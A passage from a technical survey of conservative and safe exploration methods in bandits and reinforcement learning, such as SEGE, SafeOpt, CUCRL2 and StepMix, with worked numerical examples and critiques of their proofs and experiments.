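| Method | Patients until the lower bound on m reaches 0.45 |
|---|---|
| New drug alone, without a limit | 45 |
| New drug alone under a running floor, with nine standard treatments per try | 450 at most |
| Mixture with a growing share | About 750 |
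| Mixture with a fixed share of 10% | About 4,440 |

For the same precision, cutting the tolerance to 1% multiplies the running-floor figure by 10 and the fixed-share figure by 100. A smaller tolerance makes tries less frequent under a running floor, whereas under a stage-wise limit it makes each try weaker, and the information from a try falls with the square of its strength.

This works only if the weighted average is accurate, which it may not be if the drugs interact. It also requires options that can be mixed, such as doses, prices or budget shares. A new landing page is harder to mix with an old one because there is no obvious way to define one-tenth of it.

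### The algorithm of Khezeli and Bitar

SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation) applies this idea to linear bandits with any number of features. The arms fill an ellipsoid, so every mixture of two arms is also an arm. The learner knows the noise scale and an upper bound B on the length of the weight vector. It also knows a baseline arm whose mean reward is at least b₀, and the limit b must be lower than b₀ to leave room for exploration. Each round has four steps.

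1. The learner estimates the weights by least squares and forms an ellipsoidal confidence set around them, as CLUCB does.
2. It finds the greedy arm, which is the best arm if the estimate is right.
3. It plays the greedy arm if the arm's lower bound is at least b and the learner has enough data in every direction. The measure of data is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix V from CLUCB, which has to be at least c√t in round t for a constant c that the user picks.
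4. Otherwise, it starts from the arm with the highest lower bound if that bound is at least b₀, and from the baseline if not. It plays a mixture of this arm, with weight 1 − ρ, and a random arm from the edge of the ellipsoid, with weight ρ.

If w is the longest distance between two arms, ρ may be at most

(b₀ − b)/(B · w).

Moving all the way from one arm to another changes the mean reward by at most B · w, so moving a fraction ρ of the way lowers it by at most b₀ − b.

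Step 3 has a data requirement because playing the greedy arm involves no deliberate exploration. Without the requirement, the learner could settle on a mediocre arm and never collect the data that would correct its estimate. Khezeli and Bitar prove that the requirement causes at most on the order of √n exploring rounds over n rounds, and that the expected regret is at most C√n · log n. They do not give a value for C, so the theorem bounds the regret's growth rate but not its size.

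The safety guarantee holds separately for each round t, with probability at least 1 − δₜ. A user who sets δₜ to 5% in every round could see an average of 500 violations in 10,000 rounds. To cover the whole run with a single failure probability δ, the user can set δₜ to 6δ/(π²t²), which adds up to δ over all rounds. SEGE then also satisfies the running floor.

In the simulation, the arms formed a two-dimensional disc. The baseline had a mean reward of 2.24 and the best arm 2.4. Each choice needed a mean of at least 80% of the baseline's, or about 1.79, and only about a quarter of the disc met that minimum. SEGE stayed above the minimum in all 250 runs, while CLUCB, which only has to keep its running total above a floor, chose arms below the minimum early on.

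SEGE's regret grew faster at first. With the largest permitted ρ (0.224 here), the mixture has a mean of about 2.05. An exploring round therefore loses 0.35 against the best arm, more than twice the 0.16 that a baseline round loses. If the estimates are accurate, the paper's formulas imply about 830 exploring rounds before the learner can certify the best arm.

### Fewer rounds near the baseline

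*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* replaces the greedy choice with Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing random weights near the current estimate and playing the best arm for those weights. The algorithm, SCLTS, picks this arm only from the certified set. Its fallback again mixes the baseline with a random direction. The random part has weight αr/(B + R), where r and R are the baseline's lowest and highest means.

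SCLTS also has a less demanding data requirement. The best arm's mean is above the limit by at least Δ₀ + αr, where Δ₀ is the smallest baseline gap. The learner can certify this arm once its lower bound lies no further than that below its mean, which is guaranteed when the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least

(2Dβ/(Δ₀ + αr))².

Here D is the upper bound on the length of the feature vectors, and β sets the size of the confidence set. A user who does not know Δ₀ can set it to zero. SEGE's threshold grows with the square root of time, but this one grows only with the logarithm, so the number of fallbacks is at most logarithmic in the length of the run. Total regret grows at the same rate as for Thompson sampling without a limit.

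The constants can still be large. In one of the paper's simulations, the baseline has a mean of 0.5, the best arm has a mean of 0.64 and the limit is 0.4. With the stated settings, the smallest eigenvalue must rise from 1 to at least 69, and each fallback adds only about 0.0022, so this takes over 30,000 fallbacks. But the plotted reward rises well before round 3,000, so the simulation probably used a weaker requirement than the proof does.

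The expected reward stayed above the limit in that simulation. In another, averaged over 100 runs, SEGE's regret grew faster at first than SCLTS's and varied much more between problems. These results are encouraging for a practical version of SCLTS but may not apply to the algorithm that the theorem covers.

Another version handles a baseline with unknown rewards. It compares an arm's lower bound with 1 − α times the baseline's upper bound, which counts shared errors twice, as CLUCB2 does. The main term in the bound on fallbacks has an extra factor of (2 − α)², or about 3.6 at a tolerance of 10%. Cheng's fix of subtracting the baseline's features before taking the bound should help here too.

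### When the best permitted arm is at the limit

When the limit is set relative to the baseline, the best arm always exceeds it by some margin, because that arm is at least as good as the baseline and the baseline is above the limit. With a separate safety constraint, the best safe choice may have no margin. For example, a power company's cheapest plan that doesn't overload the grid may use the grid's full capacity.

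*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies this problem. An arm x has a mean cost of θ·x, and the learner may play it only if θ·(Ax) ≤ c. The learner knows the matrix A and the limit c, but not the weights θ. It does not observe θ·(Ax), but can infer it from the costs because both depend on θ.

The Safe-LUCB algorithm begins with the arms that would be safe under any weights of length at most B, meaning those for which the length of Ax is at most c/B. The learner plays random arms from this set for a fixed number of rounds, then makes the optimistic choice within its certified set.

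The regret depends on the safety gap, which is the distance between c and the constrained quantity at the best safe arm. If the gap is positive and known, a logarithmic number of random rounds is enough to certify the best arm, and the regret grows roughly with √n. If the gap is zero, the learner can only approach the best arm. After m random rounds, the nearest certified arm still loses about 1/√m in every later round, so the total loss is about

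m + n/√m.

This is smallest when m is on the order of n^(2/3). For a million rounds, the regret is then on the order of 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A variant called GSLUCB estimates the gap during the random phase and ends the phase early if the gap is found to be positive. In a simulation, it outperformed Safe-LUCB run with an assumed gap of zero, but Amani and colleagues did not analyse its regret separately. They also left open whether the n^(2/3) rate is unavoidable. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* reports that a modified version of its UCB algorithm achieves regret of order √n · log n in this setting.

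The same paper covers a safety measure that has its own unknown weights and that the learner observes after each choice. However, its analysis assumes that the best arm does at least as well as the baseline on this measure. A drug that works better than the standard one but has slightly more side effects would violate this assumption, even if the tolerance allows them.

### Smooth rewards and SafeOpt

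Many rewards are not linear but still change gradually between nearby options. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposes SafeOpt for such problems. The learner knows a smoothness constant L such that the mean rewards of any two options differ by at most L times the distance between them. It also knows at least one option, the seed, whose mean reward meets the threshold h.

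SafeOpt models the reward as a Gaussian process, which gives every option an estimated mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near earlier measurements. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) sets out the algorithm in steps, given below for a learner that maximises reward.

1. The learner computes an interval around each estimate, a set number of standard deviations wide. It intersects this with the option's earlier intervals, so the bounds never widen.
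2. It certifies an option x if some option x′ that it has already certified satisfies: lower bound of x′ − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.
3. It lists the candidates, which are the certified options whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set.
4. It lists the expanders. These are certified options that would let it certify at least one new option if their reward were as high as their upper bound.
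5. It measures the candidate or expander with the widest interval.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. They proved that it converges to the best option it can reach under the safety constraint, but they did not bound its regret along the way.

### A best option that the learner never finds

Suppose Zonlex sells a subscription, and the average reward per visit depends on the price as follows, with straight lines between the listed prices.

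| Price | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4.50 | $6 | $7.50 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The current price is $2, so a stage-wise tolerance of 10% sets the limit at 0.45. The reward changes by 0.1 per dollar, and the learner knows this rate, called the smoothness constant. For simplicity, we assume the learner's measurements are exact.

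The seed's mean is 0.05 above the limit, which certifies prices within 50 cents, from $1.50 to $2.50. At $2.50 the reward is 0.55, so the learner can go a dollar further, to $3.50. The reward there is also 0.55, which certifies prices up to $4.50. The expansion stops at $4.50, where the reward equals the limit of 0.45. The learner settles on $3, the best price in its certified set, and for as long as it runs it earns 0.1 less per visit than it would at $10, the best price overall.

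The price of $10 easily meets the limit, but the learner cannot infer this from its measurements up to $4.50. They are also consistent with a reward that keeps falling at the same rate, so any higher price might break the limit. No algorithm with the same information could try a price beyond the gap and still guarantee safety. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as finding the best option within the largest set that the learner can reach from the seed, so a learner that settles on $3 has succeeded.

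Under a running floor, nine visits at $2 would earn enough to allow one visit at $10, even if that visit earned nothing, and the learner would eventually find the better price. A company that insists on a stage-wise limit can instead look for a second seed, such as old sales data from a trial at $9.

The gap doesn't arise for linear rewards if the arms fill an ellipsoid. The learner can find all the weights by taking small steps from the baseline in every direction, and the weights determine the rewards of distant arms too. But extrapolating this way can be dangerous if the rewards are not linear. A straight line through the rewards at $2 and $3 would predict 0.90 at $6, where the true reward is 0.30.

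SafeOpt is more cautious, but it depends on the smoothness constant, L. If Zonlex set L at 0.2 per dollar, twice the true value, the learner would take smaller steps and approach the same limits more slowly. If Zonlex set L at 0.05, the first measurement at $2 would certify all prices from $1 to $3, although the reward at $1 is only 0.40. After a measurement at $3, the learner would accept prices up to $6. A larger constant is therefore the safer choice when the true value is uncertain.

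*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that popular variants of SafeOpt omit the smoothness constant when they compute the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), for example, uses such a variant to tune the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft. These variants certify options from the bounds of the Gaussian process alone, so safety depends on whether the model correctly describes how quickly the reward can change.

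SafeOpt also uses measurements to expand the certified set where expansion cannot improve the result. In the example, the reward at $1.50 is about 0.45, so no price between $1 and $1.50 can earn more than 0.50, which is less than the 0.60 that $3 is already known to earn. With noisy measurements, SafeOpt would still test prices near $1.50 to see whether lower prices are also safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) raises this objection and proposes ITL, a method that expands only towards options that might be the best.

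### Sharing data between learners

Small steps yield little information, so data from other learners is especially useful under a stage-wise limit. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, N agents all play the same arm in each round. Each sees its own noisy reward, and they average their results by exchanging messages with neighbours in a network. This should reduce the noise by a factor of √N.

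The experiments measured the error in the estimated weights after 1,000 rounds, averaged over 50 runs. The last column shows the error expected under the square-root rule, given the error of a single agent.

| Agents | Measured error | Error predicted by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00326 | 0.00326 |
| 10 | 0.00106 | 0.00103 |
| 100 | 0.000554 | 0.000326 |
| 1,000 | 0.000517 | 0.000103 |

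Ten agents achieve the full gain, but going from 100 to 1,000 agents reduces the error by only 7%. The paper claims that regret also falls with √N, apart from the effect of communication. But the confidence width in its bound has two terms that do not depend on N, one for the penalty on large weights and one for errors in the averaging. In the experiments' settings, these terms make up over 98% of the width even for a single agent, so the proven bound hardly improves with more agents.

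The limit applies to the average reward across the network. In a group of hospitals that all give the same treatment, the average effect could meet the limit while patients at one hospital do much worse than they would on the standard treatment. In the reported experiments, the network's expected reward stayed above the limit throughout, and regret was lower when each agent had more neighbours.

In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, each task has its own choices and limit. Every task's weights are a combination of the same few hidden patterns. With 100 tasks, 100 features and two shared patterns, the learner has to estimate about 400 numbers instead of 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about 700 times lower than for separate learners.

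The learner starts with mixtures of the baseline and random directions, then plays the greedy choice for each task without first checking a lower bound. Safety depends on a theorem that the estimates are accurate enough once the learner has collected enough data, but the required amount includes an unspecified constant. The theorem also assumes that the features of the chosen options are random draws, which the paper describes as restrictive after the first phase. A user therefore has no direct way to confirm that a particular greedy choice is safe.

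In experiments with simulated data, neither this shared method nor a separate copy of SCLTS for each task ever broke the limit, and the shared method had lower regret. Two methods that did not enforce the limit had even lower regret but broke it many times. The shared method also did well in a test based on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. However, all five tasks in that test had identical weights, which is the most favourable case for sharing data, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001 on ratings scaled from 0 to 1.

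## Conservative exploration in reinforcement learning

In a bandit, the learner adds to its budget every time it falls back on the baseline. In an MDP, falling back may not add to the budget, because an earlier action may have led to a state that the baseline would never have reached and where the baseline earns little reward.

Suppose Zonlex tries a page that presses visitors hard to buy. It earns 0.9 in one round but annoys people, so the old page earns 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the next ten rounds. With a tolerance of 10%, the floor rises by 0.45 a round. The new page adds 0.45 to the budget, so a bandit learner that knew its reward would approve it even with no budget. When the learner returns to the old page, each of the next ten rounds subtracts 0.25. The total falls below the floor in the second round and is 2.05 below it after the tenth. The learner needs another 41 rounds on the old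 page to make up the difference.

### Four ways to state the floor

Garcelon and colleagues consider four versions of the reward floor for an MDP that never resets. The simplest replaces each arm's mean with the policy's gain, its long-run average reward per step. But a policy may take a long time to reach that average. For example, a policy that earns nothing for 20 steps and 0.8 a step afterwards has a gain of 0.8. A floor on gains would count its first 20 steps as a reward of 16, although it earned nothing during them. A learner that kept switching between such policies could meet this floor forever without earning any reward.

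As described earlier, even the optimal policy may break a floor on realised rewards through bad luck. Taking expectations on both sides removes the luck. The learner's expected total reward, averaged over all possible runs of its algorithm, would then have to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. This captures the effect of actions on later states, but the learner sees only one of those runs. It could build a model of the MDP and simulate its own algorithm in it, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, and its estimate of the total reward would become less accurate over time. If the model's error per step shrinks as 1/√t, for instance, the error in the total is about 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000.

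Garcelon and colleagues therefore keep a conditional version. Let π₁, …, πₜ be the policies that the learner used in steps 1 to t. The floor is

expected total reward of π₁, …, πₜ, followed in that order from the first state ≥ (1 − α) · expected total reward of the baseline over t steps, for every t.

This treats the list of policies as fixed, although the learner chose them in response to earlier rewards. Because the list differs from run to run, the floor has to hold with high probability. It is the counterpart of summing the means of the chosen arms in a bandit, and the learner can check it with the data it has.

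The conditional floor applies to the learner's choice of policies, not to the state the learner ends up in. If a policy had a 1% chance of leading to a bad state, that state gets a weight of only 1%, even if the learner ended up there.

### The steps of CUCRL2

CUCRL2 adds a test for this floor to UCRL2, an established algorithm for learning in MDPs. It divides the run into episodes, which here are periods in which the learner keeps the same policy. The state carries over from one episode to the next. Each episode has five steps.

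1. The learner estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities for every action in every state. With confidence bounds around these estimates, it forms a set of plausible MDPs.
2. It finds the optimistic policy, the one with the highest gain in any plausible MDP.
3. It computes a pessimistic value for this policy, which is the lowest gain the policy has in any plausible MDP.
4. It tests whether following the policy for an episode could breach the floor. If not, it follows the policy. Otherwise it falls back to the baseline.
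5. It ends the episode once it has used some action in some state more often than in all earlier episodes together, or once the episode is one step longer than the previous one.

The limit on episode length in step 5 matters for the test because the learner commits to a whole episode at a time, rather than a single round as in a bandit, so the test needs a maximum length in advance.

The learner also updates its model when it falls back to the baseline policy. Data on how an action changes the state are useful whichever policy chose the action, so a baseline that visits many states also helps the learner evaluate other policies.

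### Deriving the test

The test has to convert gains into expected total rewards, so it must correct for transient reward, the reward that a policy gains or loses before it settles to its long-run average. The span of a policy is the largest difference that the starting state makes to its total reward in the long run. For the old page in the Zonlex example, the span is 10 · 0.3 = 3. If a policy has gain g and span s, its expected total reward over T steps lies between T · g − s and T · g + s.

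Let episode j last Tⱼ steps, and let gⱼ and sⱼ be the pessimistic gain of its policy and the span that goes with it. The baseline has a known gain g_b and span s_b. Up to the end of the proposed episode k, the learner's policies earn at least the sum of Tⱼgⱼ − sⱼ over all k episodes. The baseline would have earned at most g_b times the number of steps, plus s_b. The floor therefore holds if

[sum over j < k of Tⱼ(gⱼ − (1 − α)g_b) − sⱼ] + Tₖ(gₖ − (1 − α)g_b) − sₖ − (1 − α)s_b ≥ 0.

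(This leaves out a small allowance for numerical error in the gains.) The learner does not yet know Tₖ, but Tₖ cannot exceed Tₖ₋₁ + 1. If the proposed policy might earn less per step than the floor requires, the learner uses this maximum for Tₖ. Otherwise it sets the term containing Tₖ to zero.

In the Zonlex example, the last term is 0.9 · 3 = 2.7. This allows for the baseline's best possible start, and it is also large enough to cover the 2.5 that the budget loses while visitors are annoyed.

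In the main text, the test uses g_b where it should use (1 − α)g_b for past episodes, and it omits the proposed policy's span. With this version, each fallback would subtract a span from the budget and add nothing, so the learner would stay with the baseline forever. The proof in the appendix uses the correct terms.

Even the correct test is cautious. A fallback episode of T steps adds αg_bT − s_b to the exploration budget. In the inventory experiment described below, the baseline has a gain of g_b = 0.565 and a span of s_b = 0.651, so at a tolerance of α = 10%, a fallback episode must last 12 steps before it adds anything. If the episodes lengthen as fast as the rule allows and the learner assumes that a new policy earns no reward, it first tries the policy after 41 fallback episodes, or 861 steps. That trial can last up to 42 steps. A bandit learner would need only 378 baseline rounds to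 explore for that long.

Much of this extra caution is unnecessary. Consecutive fallback episodes form one long run on the baseline, so subtracting the span once is enough. The first try could then begin after 231 steps and last up to 22 steps.

Garcelon and colleagues assume that the company knows the gain and span of its baseline from past data. This is reasonable for the gain, but the span also depends on how the baseline performs in states it rarely visits, and the company may have few records of those. If both are unknown, the learner can use an optimistic estimate of the baseline's total reward and a pessimistic estimate of the reward from the times it fell back on the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues call this approach very pessimistic, and like CLUCB2, it counts the same error twice.

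### Why the bound on fallbacks grows with time

In bandits with fixed means, the number of fallbacks hardly depends on the length of the run. For CUCRL2, the proven bound on baseline steps grows with the square root of the number of steps T. For long runs, and apart from constants and logarithms, it is

(D + Υ + s_b) · √(SAT)/(αg_b),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D and Υ are travel times explained below. Total regret still grows as √T, the same rate as for UCRL2 without a floor.

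One reason is the correction for transient reward. Switching arms in a bandit has no after-effects, but each new episode in an MDP may begin in an unfavourable state, so the test subtracts a span for each episode. An episode can be at most one step longer than the last, so a run of 70,000 steps has at least 374 episodes and a run four times as long has at least 748. The total deduction therefore grows with the square root of time, and each baseline step offsets only αg_b of it. The proof's allowance for random transitions also grows with the square root of time.

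However, this growth seems to be an artifact of the proof. After t steps, the deductions and estimation errors add up to roughly C√t for a constant C, while the tolerance has added αg_bt to the budget. The test must therefore pass once t exceeds about C²/(αg_b)², and the learner never falls back after that. The √T appears because the proof counts every episode in the run instead of only those before the last fallback. Counting only the earlier episodes would make the bound grow only through logarithmic factors, although C could still be very large.

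### What ergodicity adds

The analysis assumes that the MDP is ergodic, so every policy eventually reaches every state from every other state. Each policy therefore has a finite span and the same gain from every starting state. The assumption rules out permanent traps, and therefore many of the situations in which people worry most about exploration.

UCRL2 by itself needs a weaker assumption, that some policy can get from any state to any other. D is the expected time this takes for the most distant pair of states under the best policy for the journey, and Υ is the corresponding time under the worst policy. Υ can be far larger than D. For example, suppose a robot in a row of six rooms moves in its intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. It crosses from the left end to the right in about six steps on average if it always tries to go right, but in about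 83,000 if it always tries to go left.

The bound depends on Υ because the learner needs lower bounds on the reward of every policy it has followed, including bad ones, to stay above the floor. UCRL2 needs only upper bounds, which D is enough to control. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a learner can stay above a floor without assuming ergodicity and without this dependence on Υ.

### Inventory and maintenance experiments

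In the inventory experiment, a shop can store up to six units and decides each month how many to order. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, storage costs 1 per unit, and each unit sold brings in 8. All levels of demand are equally likely. The baseline restocks to four units whenever the stock falls below four. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its gain is 0.565, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. Always following the baseline would lead to a regret of about 2,660 over the experiment's 70,000 steps.

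Averaged over 100 runs, CUCRL2's regret first grew at the baseline's rate. CUCRL2 then alternated between the baseline and optimistic policies, and eventually behaved like UCRL2, sooner at higher tolerances. During the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 always met the floor at every tolerance tried, while UCRL2 violated it a significant share of the time, especially at low tolerances.

A harder test involved maintaining a machine with several parts that share a load. The MDP had 121 states and four actions, and the tolerance was only 0.1%. UCRL2 was below the floor 53% of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns. CUCRL2 never fell below the floor. The baseline probably made this easier, because it chose a random action 30% of the time. Falling back on it therefore also produced data about actions that its rule would not have chosen.

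Unlike the version in the theorem, the version of CUCRL2 in these experiments re-evaluates all past policies at every episode, as Conservative UCB does with its arms. The lower bounds remain valid, but the regret proof no longer applies. The experiments also use simplified confidence intervals without the factor that covers all time steps at once, so the observed safety is evidence about a practical variant and doesn't confirm the theorem.

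### When every episode starts afresh

Many tasks have natural resets. A robot returns to its starting point after each attempt, and a clinic begins again with each patient. Suppose every episode lasts H steps and starts in the same state. With V for a policy's value over one episode, the floor after k episodes is

V(π₁) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(baseline).

In the episodic setting, the constraint is the bandit floor with policies as arms. The learner can be stuck in a bad state only until the episode ends, so, as in bandits, every episode played with the baseline adds α times the baseline's value to the budget. The learner doesn't need the span or ergodicity.

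CUCB-VI, Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, computes a lower bound on a policy's value by working backwards from the last step of an episode. At the last step, the bound for each state is the estimated reward of the policy's action minus an allowance for uncertainty. At earlier steps, the bound also includes the average bound over the possible next states. The bound at the first step is the lower bound on the policy's value. The learner sums these values over its exploratory episodes, adds the baseline's known value for each episode in which it used the baseline, and compares the total with the floor.

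They tried it on a 3-by-4 grid with a goal and a pit, using a baseline that walks around the pit. Without the test, the learner fell below the floor in 83% of the first 300 episodes at a tolerance of 5%. A later comparison in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* used nearly the same grid with a tolerance of 10%, and CUCB-VI never fell below the floor.

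CUCB-VI probably falls back to the baseline policy more often than it needs to. It keeps the lower bound that each policy had when the learner followed it, a practice that Cheng found to hurt performance in linear bandits. As printed, it also discards the data from fallback episodes, unlike CUCRL2.

The number of fallback episodes follows the familiar parabola. With Δ₀ for the baseline gap in value per episode, Yang and colleagues obtain C² = H³SA for a learner with the best known ordinary regret, where the analysis of CUCB-VI has H⁵S²A. The difference is a factor of SH², which is 1,200 for 12 squares and episodes of ten steps. Suppose the grid has four actions, the baseline has a value of 5, the best policy has a value of 6 and the tolerance is 10%. Without constants and logarithms, the tighter formula then gives

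48,000/(4 · 0.5 · 1.5) = 16,000 baseline episodes,

and the older one gives about 19 million. Even the smaller figure is far above the 167 rounds in the earlier example with five arms, because the learner has to find out what every action does in every state at every step.

The lower bound of Yang and colleagues also covers MDPs, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But in their setting, a baseline episode ends immediately with a fixed reward, and the learner gets no data from it. With a real baseline, the learner observes which states the baseline visits and what happens there. A learner with an informative baseline may therefore need fewer episodes than the lower bound suggests.

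### A limit in every episode

A running floor across episodes has the same drawback as in the clinic example, where good results for earlier patients can offset a bad result for the current one. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) require that, with high probability, the policy's value is at least γ in every episode, where γ is set below the baseline's value. The learner cannot carry over gains from earlier episodes, so its exploration in each episode can lose at most κ, the difference between the baseline's value and γ.

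Their algorithm, StepMix, relies on late deviations from the baseline doing only limited damage. For example, a learner that follows the baseline until the last step can lose at most one step's reward. StepMix therefore builds candidate policies that each follow the baseline for some number of steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, and computes a lower bound on the value of each candidate. The following numbers illustrate this for three-step episodes and a limit of 1.8.

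| Steps on the baseline | Steps on the optimistic policy | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.0 |

The candidate with two baseline steps is the boldest that meets the limit. The next one falls short, and it differs only in what the learner does in step 2. StepMix mixes the two by choosing at random in that step. It follows the optimistic policy with probability

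ρ = (1.9 − 1.8)/(1.9 − 1.7) = 0.5

and the baseline otherwise, which makes the lower bound exactly 1.8. As the learner collects data, the lower bounds rise and it leaves the baseline earlier in the episode. If no candidate meets the limit, not even the baseline itself, it follows the baseline to collect more data.

EpsMix, a simpler algorithm in the same paper, randomly picks either the optimistic policy or the baseline at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. With the same numbers, it would pick the optimistic policy with probability 20%, since 0.2 · 1.0 + 0.8 · 2.0 = 1.8. The limit holds only on average over this random choice. In a clinic, one patient in five would receive a treatment plan with a guaranteed value of only 1.0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix is less conservative in this sense. StepMix also meets the limit only on average over its random step, but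 in this example the less safe of its two plans has a lower bound of 1.7.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also mixes baseline and exploratory episodes at random. Its algorithm keeps each exploratory policy and the probability of playing it fixed until the learner plays that policy. The proof gives a positive lower bound on this probability, so the learner eventually plays each exploratory policy.

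Li and colleagues prove that the limit adds to the regret of StepMix and does not multiply it. Over K episodes, and apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀ · (1/κ² + S/κ).

In earlier algorithms for general constraints in each episode, the whole main term was multiplied by 1/κ. Li and colleagues also say that the added term matches the lower bound of Yang and colleagues up to a constant, but this is true only when the baseline gap Δ₀ is small compared with κ. The lower bound has 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) where StepMix has 1/κ², which is larger by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ. With a baseline value of 2 and a gap of 0.5, this factor is 3.5 at a tolerance of 10% and 26 at 1%. The lower bound is for the weaker running floor, so it is unclear how much of this difference the stricter limit makes unavoidable.

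The experiments used small random MDPs with three-step episodes. With five states and five actions, neither StepMix nor EpsMix broke the limit in ten trials per setting, while an unconstrained algorithm broke it in early episodes. In another MDP with four states and two actions, Li and colleagues compared StepMix and EpsMix with two algorithms for general constraints. DOPE stopped following the baseline sooner but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never stopped following it.

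Sometimes a safe policy is known only through records of its use, such as the notes of experienced doctors. Li and colleagues show that StepMix can learn a baseline from such records if they contain on the order of H⁵SA/κ′² episodes, where κ′ is half the difference between the value of the recorded policy and the limit. In their test the limit was 2.2 and no policy could have a value above 3, so κ′ was at most 0.4 and the formula gives at least 38,000 episodes, ignoring constants. They used 5,000 and 8,000, and learning from the records hardly affected the results. Either the theorem requires far more episodes than such small problems need, or its guarantee was not needed there.

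### A baseline that improves with the data

StepMix keeps the same limit throughout the run, so even after the learner has found a much better policy, it may still give a later patient one that is barely above that limit. In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Xu and colleagues propose a stricter rule. They compare each episode with a conservative policy that the learner re-estimates from all the data so far, and let the episode fall short of it by at most a fixed exploration budget. For example, with a starting value of 0.5 and a budget of 0.05, the first patient's treatment must have a value of at least 0.45. Once the learner has established a treatment with a value of 0.6, the limit for later patients rises to 0.55.

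The method aims to spread exploration over many episodes so that nobody receives treatment much worse than one already known to be good. The learner follows an optimistic policy and overrides it when needed to stay within the budget. *Mind the Gap* is the workshop version of *Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The researchers tested the method on a sepsis treatment task.

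Overriding a policy partway through an episode also affects what the learner can achieve. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which starts from a known safe policy, splits the regret into a part that comes from learning and a part that comes from the difference between the best policy and the same policy with safety overrides. Better reward estimates reduce the first part, but the second disappears only if the learner no longer has to override the best policy.

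### Evaluating policies without a model

CUCRL2, CUCB-VI and StepMix all estimate what every action does in every state. This is impossible if the state is continuous, like the position and speed of a car. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* introduces COPTIMIST, which evaluates policies directly from recorded episodes.

The learner uses importance weighting to estimate a new policy's mean reward from data collected under an old one. Suppose the old policy chose a certain action half the time and the new one would choose it 80% of the time. The action earns 1 and the alternative earns 0. The learner multiplies the reward by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 whenever the action appears in the old data. The average over all cases is then 0.8, the mean reward of the new policy. For a whole episode, the weight is the probability of the episode under the new policy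 divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the learner does not need them.

The learner usually has data from several policies, and COPTIMIST divides by the average probability under all of them. It also caps the weights at a maximum, which makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased. It adds and subtracts an allowance for error to get upper and lower bounds on the value of any policy. It then works like Conservative UCB, with policies in place of arms.

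The method works only if the policies overlap. If the old policy never took an action that the new one would take, no weight can make up for the missing data. The proof therefore assumes a limit on how much any possible policy can differ from the mixture of those already used. Differences between policies compound over long episodes. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.8 in each step and the old one with probability 0.5, an episode that consists only of this action has a weight of about 110 after ten steps and about 10⁶¹ after 300. In the experiments, COPTIMIST avoids this by drawing the policy's parameters at random once per episode, so the weight depends on one draw instead of 300.

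Under the overlap assumption, the best-case regret has the familiar two parts, one that grows as √K and one due to the floor that is proportional to Δ₀/(αV(αV + Δ₀)), where V is the baseline's value. On the grid with the pit, COPTIMIST never broke the floor but had higher regret than CUCB-VI, which benefits from a model when there are few states.

The continuous test was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to leave a valley. Episodes lasted 300 steps, the baseline had a value of 17 and the tolerance was 50%. COPTIMIST never fell below the floor and did almost as well as its unconstrained counterpart, which fell below it for a while. But the experimenters had capped the allowance for error at 20 because the proven allowance was too cautious. With some other caps, the learner took more than 5,000 episodes to converge. The result therefore shows that a tuned version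 can work at a generous tolerance, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that version.

For larger problems, the paper drops importance weighting and combines any learning algorithm with a neural network that estimates the values of policies. To measure uncertainty, the learner trains several such networks on different samples of its data and compares their estimates. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, this kept the learner close to the baseline's performance early on, while the unconstrained version fell far below it. In two simulated walking and running tasks, the learner stayed above the floor most of the time. To keep it above the floor all of the time, the experimenters had to set a stricter tolerance in the test than the one they wanted to guarantee, because even the pessimistic estimates were often too high.

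## Harms that a reward floor does not prevent

A learner can stay above the reward floor in every round and still do serious damage. The floor constrains only total expected reward, so it does not prevent harm that the reward fails to measure, or rule out a small chance of disaster when the average is high enough. In an MDP, the learner also relies on being able to return to the baseline and earn its usual reward, which does not help after a permanent loss. Researchers have developed separate methods for these problems, and each needs information that a conservative bandit does not.

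### Costs that the reward leaves out

Suppose Zonlex tries a page that hides the option to decline a paid extra. Its mean reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the old page, but one visitor in five pays for something they didn't want. With a tolerance of 10%, each round on this page adds 0.15 to the budget on average. The learner will therefore show it as often as it can, and a stricter tolerance would not change that.

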